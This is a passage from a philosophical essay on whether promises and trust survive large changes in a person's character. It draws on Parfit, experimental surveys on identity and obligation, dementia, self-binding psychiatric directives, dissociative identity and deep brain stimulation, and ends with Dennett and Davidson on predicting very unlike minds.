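Palmer, in *Parfit, the Reductionist View, and Moral Commitment*, describes a penniless artist who is about to throw himself off a bridge when a wealthy investor stops him and offers to make him famous. In return, the artist promises to help the investor if he is ever in need. Years later, the artist is rich and famous, and the investor, ruined by dishonest employees, is living on the street. The investor asks the artist to keep his promise. If people who change enough become later selves, the artist could say that neither party to the promise still exists, because both men have changed so much. Palmer thinks we would all find this repugnant.

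We would think it wrong of the artist to turn this man away, but perhaps not only because of the promise. The artist owes him his life and his fortune, and turning him away would be shabby even if the artist had promised nothing. Palmer has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the artist's ingratitude. We ask people for promises mainly because they may change. A lender hardly needs a promise from someone who is certain to keep wanting to repay. If promises stopped binding people when they changed, they would fail in the cases we want them for.

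This shows that promises have to survive many changes, but not that they have to survive all of them. Maria wanted Daniel's promise to protect her if he grew careless or fell out with her. She probably wasn't thinking of a severe brain injury. So someone could agree with Palmer about ordinary changes of mind and still think Parfit has a point about the most extreme changes.

Palmer also asks how someone could be obliged only to a certain degree to keep a secret, since one either tells it or doesn't. But obligations can differ in weight. A bad headache is reason enough to break a promise to meet for lunch, but not a promise to be a friend's best man. If an old promise of secrecy had weakened, a smaller reason would justify breaking it. Palmer's objection that there are many kinds of connection, and that we don't know which ones count, is harder to answer. Daniel remembers the loan perfectly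 but is no longer patient. Parfit offers no way to weigh one against the other, so two honest people could disagree indefinitely about how much of a debt was left.

We also don't need the idea of later selves to explain the cases that seem to support it. Palmer imagines a soldier who gives up a secret under torture. The torture is enough to excuse him, so we don't need to add, as we could on Parfit's view, that it has left him only weakly connected to the recruit who swore to keep the secret. If he had instead grown cynical over the years and told the secret in a bar, few of us would excuse him, however little he resembled the recruit.

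### Treating the future as one's own

Palmer finds most of Parfit's account of identity convincing, but thinks we have practical reasons to treat whole persons as the parties to a promise. He acknowledges that this is close to Christine Korsgaard's view in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989). She supposes that Parfit is right and that she is not, in any deep sense, identical to whoever will have her experiences in the future. She argues that she still has practical rather than metaphysical reasons to regard herself as the same rational agent as the one who will occupy her body.

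Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, distinguishes two arguments that an agent must identify with her future self. The first is that most of what we care about takes time. A woman who begins a medical degree must think of the doctor who will qualify in six years as herself, or she would have no reason to sit through the lectures. The second argument applies even if a series of different agents occupies one body. Almost any choice the present agent makes will take time to carry out, so she has to identify with the later agent who will finish what she starts.

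Anomaly replies that this argument doesn't show that one agent lasts a whole life. A rewarding project may take a few weeks and a friendship may last several months, so the argument shows only that an agent must last for some time, which Parfit can accept. A later agent would also have no reason to complete her predecessor's plans if they went against her own interests.

Korsgaard's argument helps explain what it takes to make a promise, but it explains less about keeping one. If Daniel tells Maria that he will repay her in the spring, but thinks of his future self as someone else, he is at best predicting what that person will do. To promise sincerely, he has to regard the repayment as something he will do himself. But when spring comes, he could disown what he said in the autumn and still plan the rest of his life.

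Fairness is a better reason for Daniel not to disown the promise. He still benefits from what his earlier self left him, including his savings, his qualifications and Maria's friendship. He would also accept a refund of tax he had overpaid before he changed. It is unfair for him to accept what was due to his earlier self but refuse what that self owed. This argument doesn't depend on any deep fact about identity, though it would be weaker for someone whose earlier self had left him only debts.

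### Does trust need a deeper self?

Buechner (2020), in *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust*, makes the much stronger claim that trust is incompatible with reductionism about the self. Reductionism is the view that a person's existence over time consists only in physical and psychological relations such as those Parfit describes. The alternative is that a person has a "substantial self", which thinks and acts and which persists through all the person's changes.

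In Buechner's model, Maria trusts Daniel only if she has a normative expectation that he will repay her, meaning roughly that she holds him to it and considers him responsible for it. Buechner adds that people can't trust others unless they trust themselves, including their future selves. If reductionism is true, a person's future self may be so different that it amounts to someone else, so trusting it would be imprudent. Buechner also asks who would have a motive or take the blame if Daniel is nothing but a stream of connected memories.

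That question misdescribes reductionism. Parfit agrees that we are thinkers and agents, not thoughts and actions. He denies only that an agent exists separately from a body and a series of connected events. Similarly, a nation consists only of its people and the relations among them, but it can borrow money and be held responsible if it defaults.

A substantial self would also give Maria little reassurance. Even if Daniel has one, and it persisted unaltered through his two years abroad, he could still have become a swindler. Maria would know that he was the same man who had always repaid her, but not whether he would repay her now. Buechner is right that a future self might turn out to be untrustworthy, but that risk exists on any view of what selves are.

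It is also doubtful that trusting others requires trusting yourself. A gambler who hands his wages to his sister on payday trusts her because he doesn't trust himself. Buechner replies to such cases that the self-trust we need is confidence in our own basic reasoning, without which we couldn't judge whether anyone else deserved trust. That is reasonable, but the gambler has this confidence, and so does someone who expects her values to be very different in twenty years. If self-trust means only this confidence, reductionists can have it too.

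Buechner also concedes that stable relations of trust would still form if everyone believed in a substantial self and nobody had one, which seems to give up the claim in its strict form. Trust would then require at most that people believe in such selves. Buechner thinks that anyone who stopped believing in them could no longer trust or be trusted, because others would suspect that he didn't feel responsible for his earlier self's commitments. But Parfit's readers still seem able to lend one another money. Someone convinced by him might reasonably hesitate to rely on a promise for forty years, or on a person about to change drastically. Over a few months, the psychological connections are usually strong enough for her to hold the other person responsible in the ordinary way.

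### Who can owe a debt?

Suppose Daniel had changed so much that he really was someone else. Maria might still be owed her 500 euros, because debts can pass from one party to another. When someone dies, the estate normally pays the creditors before the heirs receive anything. A company that takes over another may take on its debts. If Daniel's brother offered to pay in his place and Maria agreed, the brother would owe her the money even though he had never borrowed it. So a commitment can outlast the person who made it, as long as someone else takes it on.

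But Daniel's own debt can't depend on his acceptance. If he owed the 500 euros only while he accepted the debt, he could cancel it by refusing, and his promise would have been worthless to Maria from the start. She needs a rule that identifies the debtor whether or not he consents again. For human beings, the usual rule is based on numerical identity, so the same individual still owes the debt by default, however much he has changed. Someone else can take over the debt by accepting it.

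A follower of Parfit can adopt this rule as a convention that people keep because it is useful, not because it reflects a deep fact. Parfit suggested that his view threatens the principle of commitment less than the principle that criminals deserve punishment, because commitment is already conventional. Conventions can also make exceptions, and people could agree in advance that certain changes would end a promise, as death ends many marriage vows. It is harder to say what the rule should be for something that can be copied or retrained, such as an AI system.

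Some promises can't pass to anyone else, and even the person who made them may become unable to keep them. Anyone can hand over 500 euros, but if Daniel had promised always to love Maria, his brother couldn't do it for him, and neither could Daniel himself if his feelings had died. Daniel would then have failed to keep his promise because he was no longer able to, but he would still have been bound by it. He might still owe her an apology, or an honest attempt to behave as a loving person would.

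### Promises that nobody believes

According to assurance theories of promising, the best known of which is T. M. Scanlon's, a promise binds because of what it leads the other person to expect. Roughly, if Daniel deliberately leads Maria to count on being repaid, knowing that she wants to be sure of it, he must repay her unless she releases him. On this view, he still owes her the 500 euros despite his new temperament, because she relied on his assurance when she lent the money. But the theory assumes that the man who came home is responsible for assurances given by the man who left, so it can't refute Parfit by itself.

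A new promise is more of a problem, because Maria may not believe it. Suppose Daniel promises to visit her mother in hospital on Sunday, but Maria doubts that he will and asks a cousin to go instead. Daniel's promise has given her no assurance, and she loses nothing if he stays at home. If promises bound people only by giving assurance, he would have done no wrong. Yet surely Maria could complain that he had given his word. It would also be strange if someone who became less trustworthy by breaking promises were bound by fewer of his later ones.

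A defender of the theory could say that Daniel is bound if he offers the assurance seriously, whether or not Maria accepts it. This gives the right answer about Sunday, but it changes the theory, because Daniel is now bound by what he undertook rather than by what Maria came to expect. The revised version fits better with Hawley's account of distrust, on which we distrust people only over commitments we think they have. If a promise had to be believed to create a commitment, Maria's doubts about Sunday wouldn't amount to distrust.

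A promise can bind even when the person receiving it doesn't believe it, which matters a good deal to people who have changed. Someone who has come home with a bad reputation may only be able to start again by giving his word to people who doubt it, and then keeping it.

### What people say about changed persons

Parfit called the young Russian's plea to his wife "understandable", and other philosophers have since cited the case as evidence that a large change can seem to end a person's identity. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) tested whether the size of the change explains this impression. He gave 140 people one of two stories about Phineas Gage. In one, a kind man became cruel after the accident, and in the other a cruel man became kind. Participants then read the views of two characters. The first thought that Phineas had changed but was still the same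 person, and the second thought that Phineas had ceased to exist and a different person had replaced him. Participants marked their own view on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with the first character) to 7 (strong agreement with the second). The average was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind.

A second experiment, also with 140 people, used Parfit's story of the Russian. Some participants read the original, and others read a reversed version in which the young man opposes socialism, arranges to keep the land from the peasants, and in old age wants to give it to them. The average was 3.63 for the original and 2.85 for the reversed story, so people were readier to see a new person when the Russian abandoned his generous plan than when he adopted one. But both averages were on Art's side of the midpoint, so even in Parfit's own version people leaned towards saying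 that the husband was the same man and could release his wife.

The result for the Russian calls for some caution. Art and Bart disagreed both about whether he was the same person and about whether he could release his wife, so participants couldn't answer the two questions separately. The peasants would get the land if Bart was right in the original story, and if Art was right in the reversed one. Each answer drew more support in the version where it helped the peasants, so some participants may simply have wanted them to get the land. The printed statistics are also inconsistent. Tobia reports a significant difference, but with the spread of answers he gives and groups of equal size, it would narrowly miss the usual threshold.

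The changes in the two Gage stories may also not have seemed equally large. In The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*, Vilius Dranseika suggested that people expect moral improvement, so a decline may strike them as a bigger change. He had tried to test this in a small pilot study, but participants rated both changes as so large that no difference could show.

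A more basic difficulty is that "the same person" can refer either to similarity or to numerical identity. We may say that a friend back from a semester abroad isn't the same person we used to know, without thinking that a different individual came home. In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues repeated Tobia's Gage experiment and tested for numerical identity by also asking how many people the story described, not counting the doctors, Art and Bart.

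| | Change for the worse | Change for the better |
|---|---|---|
| Tobia, Gage: average rating | 3.26 | 2.61 |
| Tobia, Russian: average rating | 3.63 | 2.85 |
| Schwenkler and colleagues, Gage: average rating | 3.32 | 2.65 |
| Schwenkler and colleagues, Gage: share who counted one person | 92.0% | 93.1% |

The direction of the change affected the ratings almost exactly as it had in Tobia's experiment, but it made no detectable difference to how many people participants counted. Of the 268 participants in the analysis, more than nine in ten counted one person in either story. Participants also agreed that the man after the accident had originally had the opposite character.

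In another experiment, Schwenkler and colleagues described a man called Jim who has damaged parts of his brain replaced, and worded the story so that it didn't imply that the patient who woke up was Jim. People were less inclined to say that the patient was "still Jim" if he had no memories, and even less if he had no moral conscience, though the difference between those two cases could have been chance. But 91% counted one person when the patient had no memories and 93% when he had no conscience, compared with 86% when his mind was unchanged. So when people say that someone is no longer the same person, they usually seem to mean that he has changed a great deal. Maria might say this of Daniel without believing that he was literally someone else.

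### What people say about their debts

In *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023) asked 289 Americans about a woman who takes out a $10,000 bank loan and gets a speeding ticket on the way home. She later suffers a head injury and receives replacement brain tissue. Some participants read that she had forgotten how to swim, and others that she had lost her moral conscience. Participants were much more inclined to see her as a different person if she had lost her conscience, but this had no detectable effect on what they thought she owed. Across both groups, 87% said she still had to repay the loan and 92% said she had to pay the ticket. More than a third of participants failed a comprehension check, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

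The researchers then separated mind from body with a story in which surgeons swap the brains of two women, Jane and Anne. Before the swap, Jane has taken out a 2,000-dollar loan, promised that sum to a charity or received a tax penalty. Participants decided which of the women's bank accounts the money should come from. Of the 257 who thought someone should still pay, 50% took it all from the account of the woman with Jane's body, and 21% from the account of the woman with Jane's brain. Most of the others divided it. The answers didn't differ detectably between the loan, the promise and the penalty.

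Later versions of the study did not support the body as strongly. In a sample of 1,500 chosen to resemble the American adult population, 35% of those who passed the comprehension checks thought a fine should follow the mind and 26% the body. For a prison sentence, the figures were 41% and 11%. In another study, 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers were more inclined than laypeople to let a fine or an employment contract follow the body.

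Some participants may have been thinking about how banks work. A bank identifies customers by their documents and faces, and Jane's account is still in Jane's name. A bank manager would naturally take the money from that account, even if he privately thought that Jane now had Anne's face. The prison question is less likely to bring such procedures to mind, which may be why so few people sent Jane's body to jail with Anne's mind in it.

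Surveys can't show that Daniel owes Maria the money. If most people thought that debts lapsed when the debtor moved abroad, they could be mistaken. But the experiments weaken an argument based on the Russian's case. If his wife's way of thinking is supposed to be natural, it matters that most people don't share it. It also matters that their answers depend on the direction of the change, which shouldn't affect who can release her from her promise. In the first study by Protzko and colleagues, people could also call someone a different person and still hold that person to their debts.

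Common opinion matters more for promises than for many other moral questions, because what people promise depends partly on how others understand their words. If nearly everyone assumes that borrowers must repay a loan even if their personality changes, then Daniel promised to repay Maria even if his did, and she lent him the money on that understanding. It is less clear what people assume when a spouse promises to ignore whatever the other may come to want in twenty years. Few couples discuss this, and they may not discover that they understood the promise differently until one of them asks to be released from it.

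## What happens to trust when a person's character changes sharply or often?

A brain disease can change one partner within a few years, so some couples have to work out what their promises covered much sooner than they expected. Other people swing between states of mind, as in bipolar disorder, or have an operation that may alter their personality. In all these cases, families, doctors and creditors have to decide what to entrust to the person, even though philosophers still disagree about later selves.

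### Losing a conscience and losing a memory

Frontotemporal dementia can change a person's character over several years, as the iron rod seems to have changed Gage's in a moment. Gligorov and Langston (2021), in *Do You Remember Who You Are?*, contrast its behavioural form with Alzheimer's disease. People with Alzheimer's first have trouble forming new memories and later struggle to recall the main events of their lives, but their personalities change relatively little. People with frontotemporal dementia may remember their lives well but lose their manners and sympathy for others, or adopt new political and religious views. Their families may not realise they are ill until their behaviour becomes hostile or embarrassing.

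Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, compared how these diseases affect the people close to the patient. They used ALS, which mainly damages movement, as a control. The survey was completed by 248 friends and relatives recruited through online support groups. About three quarters were the patient's spouse or partner, and 79% saw the patient every day. On average, they had first noticed symptoms eight years earlier.

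Participants rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed on 64 traits. Strohminger and Nichols then selected the 15 traits that other people had rated as most related to morality, such as honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness, and the 15 rated least related, such as humour and curiosity. They measured perceived identity change by asking participants whether they still knew who the patient was, how deep the changes went, whether the patient was still the same person underneath, and whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger.

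| Average rating | ALS (58 patients) | Alzheimer's (114) | Frontotemporal dementia (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person underneath (5 = completely) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Seems like a stranger (4 = all the time) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Illness impairs daily life (highest = 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The three diseases disrupted daily life about equally, so their severity doesn't explain why the patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed most changed. To find out which symptoms mattered, Strohminger and Nichols used a structural equation model, which estimates how strongly each kind of change goes with perceived identity change when the others are held constant. When moral change was one standard deviation greater, perceived identity change tended to be 0.73 standard deviations greater. Language problems had a small effect (0.15 standard deviations). Memory loss, depression and changes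 in non-moral traits had no measurable effect.

The pattern held within each type of dementia. Among patients with frontotemporal dementia, moral symptoms such as reduced empathy had a coefficient of 0.80. Among those with Alzheimer's, moral change was again the only significant predictor, though the paper gives its coefficient as 0.56 in one place and 0.52 in another. But memory loss had a coefficient of 0.28 in that group, and the study had only 114 patients, so it could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

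Participants also reported how much their relationship with the patient had deteriorated. Moral change predicted deterioration too (0.59), but the link fell almost to zero (0.06) after controlling for perceived identity change. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that moral change damages relationships by making the patient seem like someone else.

The study can't establish that order of events, because each participant answered all the questions at one time. A wife who is exhausted and angry may judge both her husband's honesty and his resemblance to his old self more harshly. Strohminger and Nichols tried a model in which the damaged relationship came first, and the links were weaker, but comparing such models is no substitute for following families from the diagnosis onwards. Participants also had to remember what the patient had been like years before, and people who join support groups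 may have had a harder time than others. The survey also didn't separate similarity from numerical identity, and a wife who says her husband seems like a stranger probably still believes he is the man she married.

Even so, she may have stopped confiding in him. Alzheimer's tends to damage a person's competence, while frontotemporal dementia tends to damage their commitment. A man with Alzheimer's may be as kind and honest as ever, but his wife can't count on him to pick up a grandchild from school. A man with frontotemporal dementia may remember when school ends but not care that the child is waiting.

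### What others owe to someone who has changed

In *The moral self and moral duties*, Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) asked whether people think they owe less to a loved one who has lost his conscience. Participants chose someone close to them and imagined that a mad scientist had swapped that person's brain with a stranger's. Some read that the swap left both minds unchanged, others that both patients had lost all their memories, and the rest that both had lost their conscience and no longer cared about anyone. In the first experiment, with 290 people, both patients would die without an injection, and there was only enough for one. In the second, with 288, participants could take one of the patients home and nurse him until he died.

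| Share who would help neither patient | Minds unchanged | Memories lost | Conscience lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 7% | 5% | 23% |
| Care at home | 16% | 28% | 32% |

The first experiment suggests that a loss of conscience weakens felt duties more than a loss of memory does. The second experiment doesn't support this, because participants felt less obliged to care for the patient after either loss, with no detectable difference between the two. They also didn't rate a patient without a conscience as any less their loved one than a patient whose mind was unchanged, which surprised the researchers.

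Everett and colleagues argue that people must be thinking about identity as well as similarity, because similarity alone wouldn't explain why their sense of duty changes when someone loses his conscience. But fear of a man who no longer cares whether others suffer could also explain the change, as could the belief that kindness is owed to people who would return it. You could refuse to nurse your brother for either reason without doubting that he is your brother. In both experiments, most participants would still have helped the patient with their loved one's brain, even after he had lost his conscience.

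Protzko and colleagues found that most people think a changed person still owes what she owed before, even if she has lost her conscience. Yet some people seem to think that they owe her less. This may be because a loan is for a definite sum that the lender has already handed over, whereas nobody has fixed how much care one friend owes another, and people may expect it to depend on how the friendship is going.

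### Binding oneself before an episode

Dementia usually changes a person in one direction, whereas people with bipolar disorder have episodes of mania or depression and recover between them. They can therefore learn from experience what they are like when ill, and plan for it. One way to do this is a self-binding directive, a document in which someone who is well consents in advance to being taken to hospital and treated during a future episode, even if she refuses at the time. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released while he listened to the Sirens.

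*An International Comparison of Psychiatric Advance Directive Policy* (Gloeckler, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man who knows that lithium works for him and that he can't tolerate the side effects of another type of drug. He also knows that he tends to refuse all medication when he is manic, but may give in if a particular loved one reads his own words back to him. So he asks to be given lithium at the first signs of mania and, if he refuses it and is clearly manic, to be admitted to hospital before he becomes a danger to anyone.

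The man with bipolar disorder resembles Parfit's young Russian, who also tried to limit what his later self could do. The Russian never returned to socialism, so nobody could later confirm that his wife had been right to refuse him. But the man with bipolar disorder will probably recover, and he can then say whether the others did what he wanted and rewrite the document if they didn't.

The Netherlands has had rules for self-binding directives since 2008. According to Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, anyone aged 16 or over can write one with the professional who treats them. An independent physician must confirm that the person has mental capacity, roughly the ability to make treatment decisions in line with their own values. The directive must state the circumstances in which compulsory treatment should start, what it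 should consist of, how long it may last and when it must stop. According to *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, a judge can ordinarily authorise compulsory care only if a mental disorder creates a risk of harm and nothing milder would prevent it. A directive lets people set their own, earlier warning signs. However, authorisation can take more than four weeks, and an episode may already have caused harm by then. According to a study of Dutch patients and professionals, few people complete these directives and doctors rarely act on them.

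Few other places go as far. Gloeckler and colleagues compared eleven jurisdictions, and they name the Netherlands and Washington State as examples of places that bind patients to their own advance consent. German law binds doctors to advance directives but doesn't let patients order their own compulsory treatment on terms they have set. England and Wales have no specific provision, but a patient can write down a request for assessment and admission, and the two doctors and the social worker who decide on admission can take it into account. Del Villar and Ryan (2020) complain in *Self‐binding directives for mental health treatment* that Australian law varies so much that it is needlessly complex for clinicians.

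### What patients think, and which self decides

The charity Bipolar UK asked its members in a 2017 survey whether a "self-binding statement" was a good idea. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77% said it definitely or probably was and 10% said it wasn't, according to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021). These figures need some caution because only about 6% of recipients completed the survey, and the question began by saying that some people think such statements are a good idea. The question also asked about respecting a care plan that the person no longer agrees with, which sounds milder than being held in a hospital. Still, a third of those who explained their answers had experienced compulsory detention, so many of them knew what they might be agreeing to.

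Among supporters who gave reasons, 89% said illness distorts their thinking. One wrote that depression makes her want to die and that she is "a different person" then. Another had already given staff permission to detain her and said, "It gives back the power to me." About half of the opponents raised practical worries, such as that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document. Two in five said their thinking in a crisis is still valid. One of them enjoyed being manic and felt that it moved life on in important ways, but didn't expect to convince a psychiatrist of this.

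That respondent has identified the main difficulty. If a person simply wants different things when well and when manic, it isn't obvious why the wishes they had when well should prevail. Having been calm enough to write them down is a weak reason. Some writers answer that the directive should express the person's long-term values, and a more radical proposal is to enforce it even while the person can still make competent decisions. Most respondents seemed to make the more modest assumption that others may overrule them only once they have lost the ability to decide. On that view, the earlier wishes prevail because the person isn't competently deciding against them, not because the values behind them are better.

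This answer doesn't help with someone who keeps that ability and comes to value mania for what it gives her. Scholten and colleagues hold that it would be wrong to override her refusal, and she seems to have as good a claim to change her mind as anyone else. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a United Nations body, goes further, rejecting the idea of impaired decision-making capacity and calling for an end to all involuntary treatment. Gergel and colleagues reply that many patients want to be able to ask for such treatment. Their survey is evidence against the claim that involuntary treatment always imposes other people's wishes on the patient, though a survey can't show that a practice respects human rights.

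Gligorov and Langston suggest another test, in which the doctor asks whether the patient is still similar enough to the person who wrote the directive. This has some appeal for dementia directives, but it would defeat the purpose of a self-binding directive, which people write because they expect to be very different when it applies. In the studies that Scholten and colleagues compared, patients, relatives and professionals worried that nobody would find the document in a crisis, that there would be no bed, or that it would be hard to tell when the patient had lost capacity, but few worried that the ill person might be someone else.

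A made-up example shows why that last problem is serious. Suppose a woman is ill in one week out of ten. Her husband recognises the signs in 90% of the weeks when she is ill, but he also thinks he sees them in 5% of the weeks when she is well. Over 1,000 weeks he will raise the alarm correctly 90 times and wrongly 45 times, so a third of his alarms will be false, even though he seems a very good judge. Now suppose he acts only when a doctor, judging independently, agrees with him. If the doctor confirms 90% of the correct alarms and 10% of the false ones, only about 5% of the alarms they act on will be false, but they will miss 19% of the weeks when she is ill, compared with 10% when her husband judged alone. Both kinds of mistake can harm her, so she has good reason to decide in advance which she would rather risk.

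### Several personalities in one person

People with dissociative identity disorder, once called multiple personality disorder, seem to alternate between distinct personalities, or "alters". Under one alter, they may not remember what they did under another. Suppose a woman borrows her neighbour's car and promises to return it on Friday. On Friday, under another alter, she sincerely denies having borrowed it.

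The philosopher Jennifer Radden takes seriously the idea that several selves can share a body in such cases, each with its own character and aims. If so, it would be hard to justify blaming one self for what another did. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Stephen Behnke argue that alters are different states of a single person, whose responsibility depends on what she could understand and control when she acted.

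American courts have mostly dealt with changes of personality in criminal cases. In *State v. Grimsley* (1982), a woman accused of drunk driving said that another personality had been in control. The Ohio court ruled that only one person had been driving, and that it didn't matter which state of consciousness she was in as long as she was conscious and acting voluntarily. In *United States v. Denny-Shaffer* (1993), a federal appeals court was more sympathetic to a woman who had abducted a newborn baby from a hospital. It held that the jury should have been able to consider an insanity defence, because there was evidence that her main, or "host", personality had not been aware of what was happening. Both courts treated the woman before them as one defendant, but they differed over which personality's awareness counted.

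A promise is easier to deal with than a crime, because the neighbour can ask for her car back without wanting anyone punished. She can't reasonably be expected to find out which alter borrowed it and wait for that one to reappear. If she treats the whole woman as the borrower, she can get her car back without resenting someone who has no memory of the loan. This puts a burden on the woman, who has to answer for promises she doesn't remember making. A notebook in which she records her promises under every alter would ease that burden and let the neighbour show her what she had agreed to.

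### Treatment that may change the patient

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send a current into a small area of the brain. It can greatly improve movement in people with Parkinson's disease, but philosophers and some doctors have feared that it also changes patients' personalities. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, searched more than 1,500 articles and concluded that this idea had become accepted without challenge. They found that only 12.5% of the first-hand studies offered significant evidence for it, and that none of the eight studies that investigated such changes included a control group.

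Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agree that such changes are probably rare, but doubt that trials could always identify their cause. Suppose a patient moves better and becomes reckless when the stimulation is on, and both effects stop when it is off. The stimulation may have made him reckless directly, or he may be making up for lost time now that he can move. To separate these explanations, researchers would need patients who had improved just as much without stimulation. Such patients may be hard to find, because doctors often use stimulation when nothing else has worked. Pugh and colleagues think the changes matter whatever their cause. This is surely right for the patient's wife, but the cause may affect treatment, since adjusting the stimulation might help if it caused the recklessness directly.

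The best evidence so far is fairly reassuring. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) asked patients with Parkinson's before surgery which three of their characteristics they most feared losing. Each patient and a partner, relative or friend rated those characteristics before the operation and six and twelve months after it. Among the 49 pairs who completed the study, average ratings rose. Of the 43 substantial changes in patients' own ratings, 38 were increases, and the five decreases occurred in four patients. The ratings of the people close to them were similar.

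There was no control group here either, and the patients chose the characteristics, most often ones such as humour and sociability, which may not be what their families depend on. *Becoming more oneself?* describes an earlier study in which Pham and colleagues tested 40 patients before surgery and three months after. Close relatives reported that the patients had become worse at thinking ahead, but the patients rated themselves as unchanged. If the relatives were right, asking the patients would not have revealed the change. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, point to the lack of randomised trials, and Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, still call the effect on personality unclear.

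Unlike dementia, stimulation is largely reversible, so doctors can ask for consent again during treatment. But the current runs continuously, so a patient normally decides whether to keep it on while it is on, and if it has made him more impulsive, that may affect his decision. A doctor could also ask him with the current off, but his symptoms may then be so bad that he would agree to anything that relieved them. If his two answers differ, the doctor still has to work out which self should decide. It would help if the patient had said before surgery which changes he would accept and whom the doctor should ask about them.

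### What kept people cooperating, and at whose expense

Written instructions and trusted relatives solve different parts of the problem. A husband can notice that his wife has stopped sleeping, but he may not remember exactly what she wanted, or may prefer what suits him. Written instructions can record her wishes, but they can't alert anyone that she is becoming ill. Patients seem to see the danger in relying on other people's judgment. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*, a systematic review, describes a study in which people with severe mental illness could either write instructions or name someone to decide for them. Overall, 76% wrote instructions, including every participant with bipolar disorder. But someone still has to carry the instructions out, so the patient still depends on other people being trustworthy. *Why have I not been told about this?* reports that in the Bipolar UK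 survey, interest in self-binding was associated with trust in mental health services. One opponent described her family as very controlling and was afraid of being committed to a plan for ever.

It is harder to say how well these practices work. Scholten and colleagues cite evidence that psychiatric advance directives in general significantly reduce involuntary admissions. Self-binding directives are too rare for anyone to know whether they do the same, and most published work on them concerns people's expectations. There may be no good substitute for supervising people with frontotemporal dementia, because they often have little insight into how they have changed and will not recover the judgment needed to renew an agreement.

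The burden often falls on the people closest to the patient. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, another review, describes interviews with 11 patients and their carers before surgery and nine months after it. Changes in the patients' personalities directly affected the carers, yet neither group seemed to have been very aware of this risk. For some patients, though, stimulation restored the personality they had before the illness. With self-binding, the patient loses freedom whenever others act too soon, and professionals have to find time to help draft a document that may never be used.

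These arrangements also change what people can trust. Suppose Daniel had bipolar disorder and spent recklessly when manic. If he told Maria this before borrowing the 3,000 euros and, while well, had his bank require his sister's signature for any large payment, Maria would be relying partly on the sister and the bank. But she could also trust Daniel, because he would have taken responsibility for what he might do when ill. If he then talked his sister into signing during a manic week, Maria might not blame him for the spending. She would have more reason to feel let down if he recovered, saw how it had happened, and left the arrangement as it was.

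## Can minds very unlike each other anticipate one another and cooperate?

The nun who gives everything away and the purchasing agent that follows a fixed formula are strange but steady, unlike a patient whose character is changing. People can get to know the nun and the agent by watching them, but some minds might be so different from ours that we would learn very little by watching them.

### Interpreting others as rational

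One way to predict someone is to work out what it would make sense for them to do. The philosopher D. C. Dennett called this the "intentional stance". You ask what they ought to believe, given what they have seen, and what they ought to want, given their needs or purpose. Then you predict that they will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. You can use this method on a chess program without knowing its code. If you leave your queen undefended, you expect the program to take it.

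Donald Davidson reached a related view by thinking about how we could interpret a speaker whose language we don't know. If the speaker makes a certain sound whenever it rains, we can take it to mean "it's raining" only if we assume the speaker is usually right about the weather. Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity. He concluded we can't treat someone as having beliefs at all unless we take most of those beliefs to be true and reasonably consistent. A mind could therefore surprise us on many points, but if it seemed wrong about everything, we would have no grounds for saying it believed anything.

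Odd motives are no great obstacle on either view. Once the shopkeeper learns that the nun wants to own nothing, he can reason about her much as he does about his other customers. But the same behaviour often fits several motives. Suppose the purchasing agent has bought paper from one mill for a year, and that mill has always been both the cheapest and the fastest. The firm can't tell whether the agent's formula favours price or speed until another mill offers cheaper paper with slower delivery. The firm could guess a human buyer's priorities from what buyers usually care about, but that guess would be much less reliable for the agent.

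The intentional stance also works on minds that reject our morals. A householder can predict that a burglar will prefer the dark side of the house. The stance stops working when a mind's aims contradict one another from one moment to the next, because then no course of action makes more sense for it than any other. In such cases, Dennett advises asking how the thing is built and what it is built to do. An engineer who could read the agent's formula would know whether it ranked price or speed first.

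### Becoming predictable to one another

Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki think accounts of this kind leave out much of what makes people predictable. Thousands of beliefs and desires could explain anything a person does, yet strangers can drive round a roundabout together without considering any of them. They can do this because they all learned the same rules and hoot at anyone who breaks them.

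Zawidzki calls this process "mindshaping". People imitate and teach one another, conform to what others do and punish those who don't, and in his view this makes them similar enough to interpret one another. McGeer stresses that people also shape themselves. When Maria tells a friend that she will be at the station at six, she is committing herself to making her words true, not just forecasting her own behaviour as an observer might. If she fails, she expects to have to explain herself.

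If our ordinary skill in predicting people depends on their following shared norms, a mind with odd motives can be easy to deal with, provided it accepts the relevant norms. A shopkeeper needn't know why a nun owns nothing, as long as she pays for what she takes. A mind that can't take up our norms would be much harder to deal with, and we would have to study it from outside, as biologists study octopuses. Blame would also be much less useful, since it works by getting someone to adjust.

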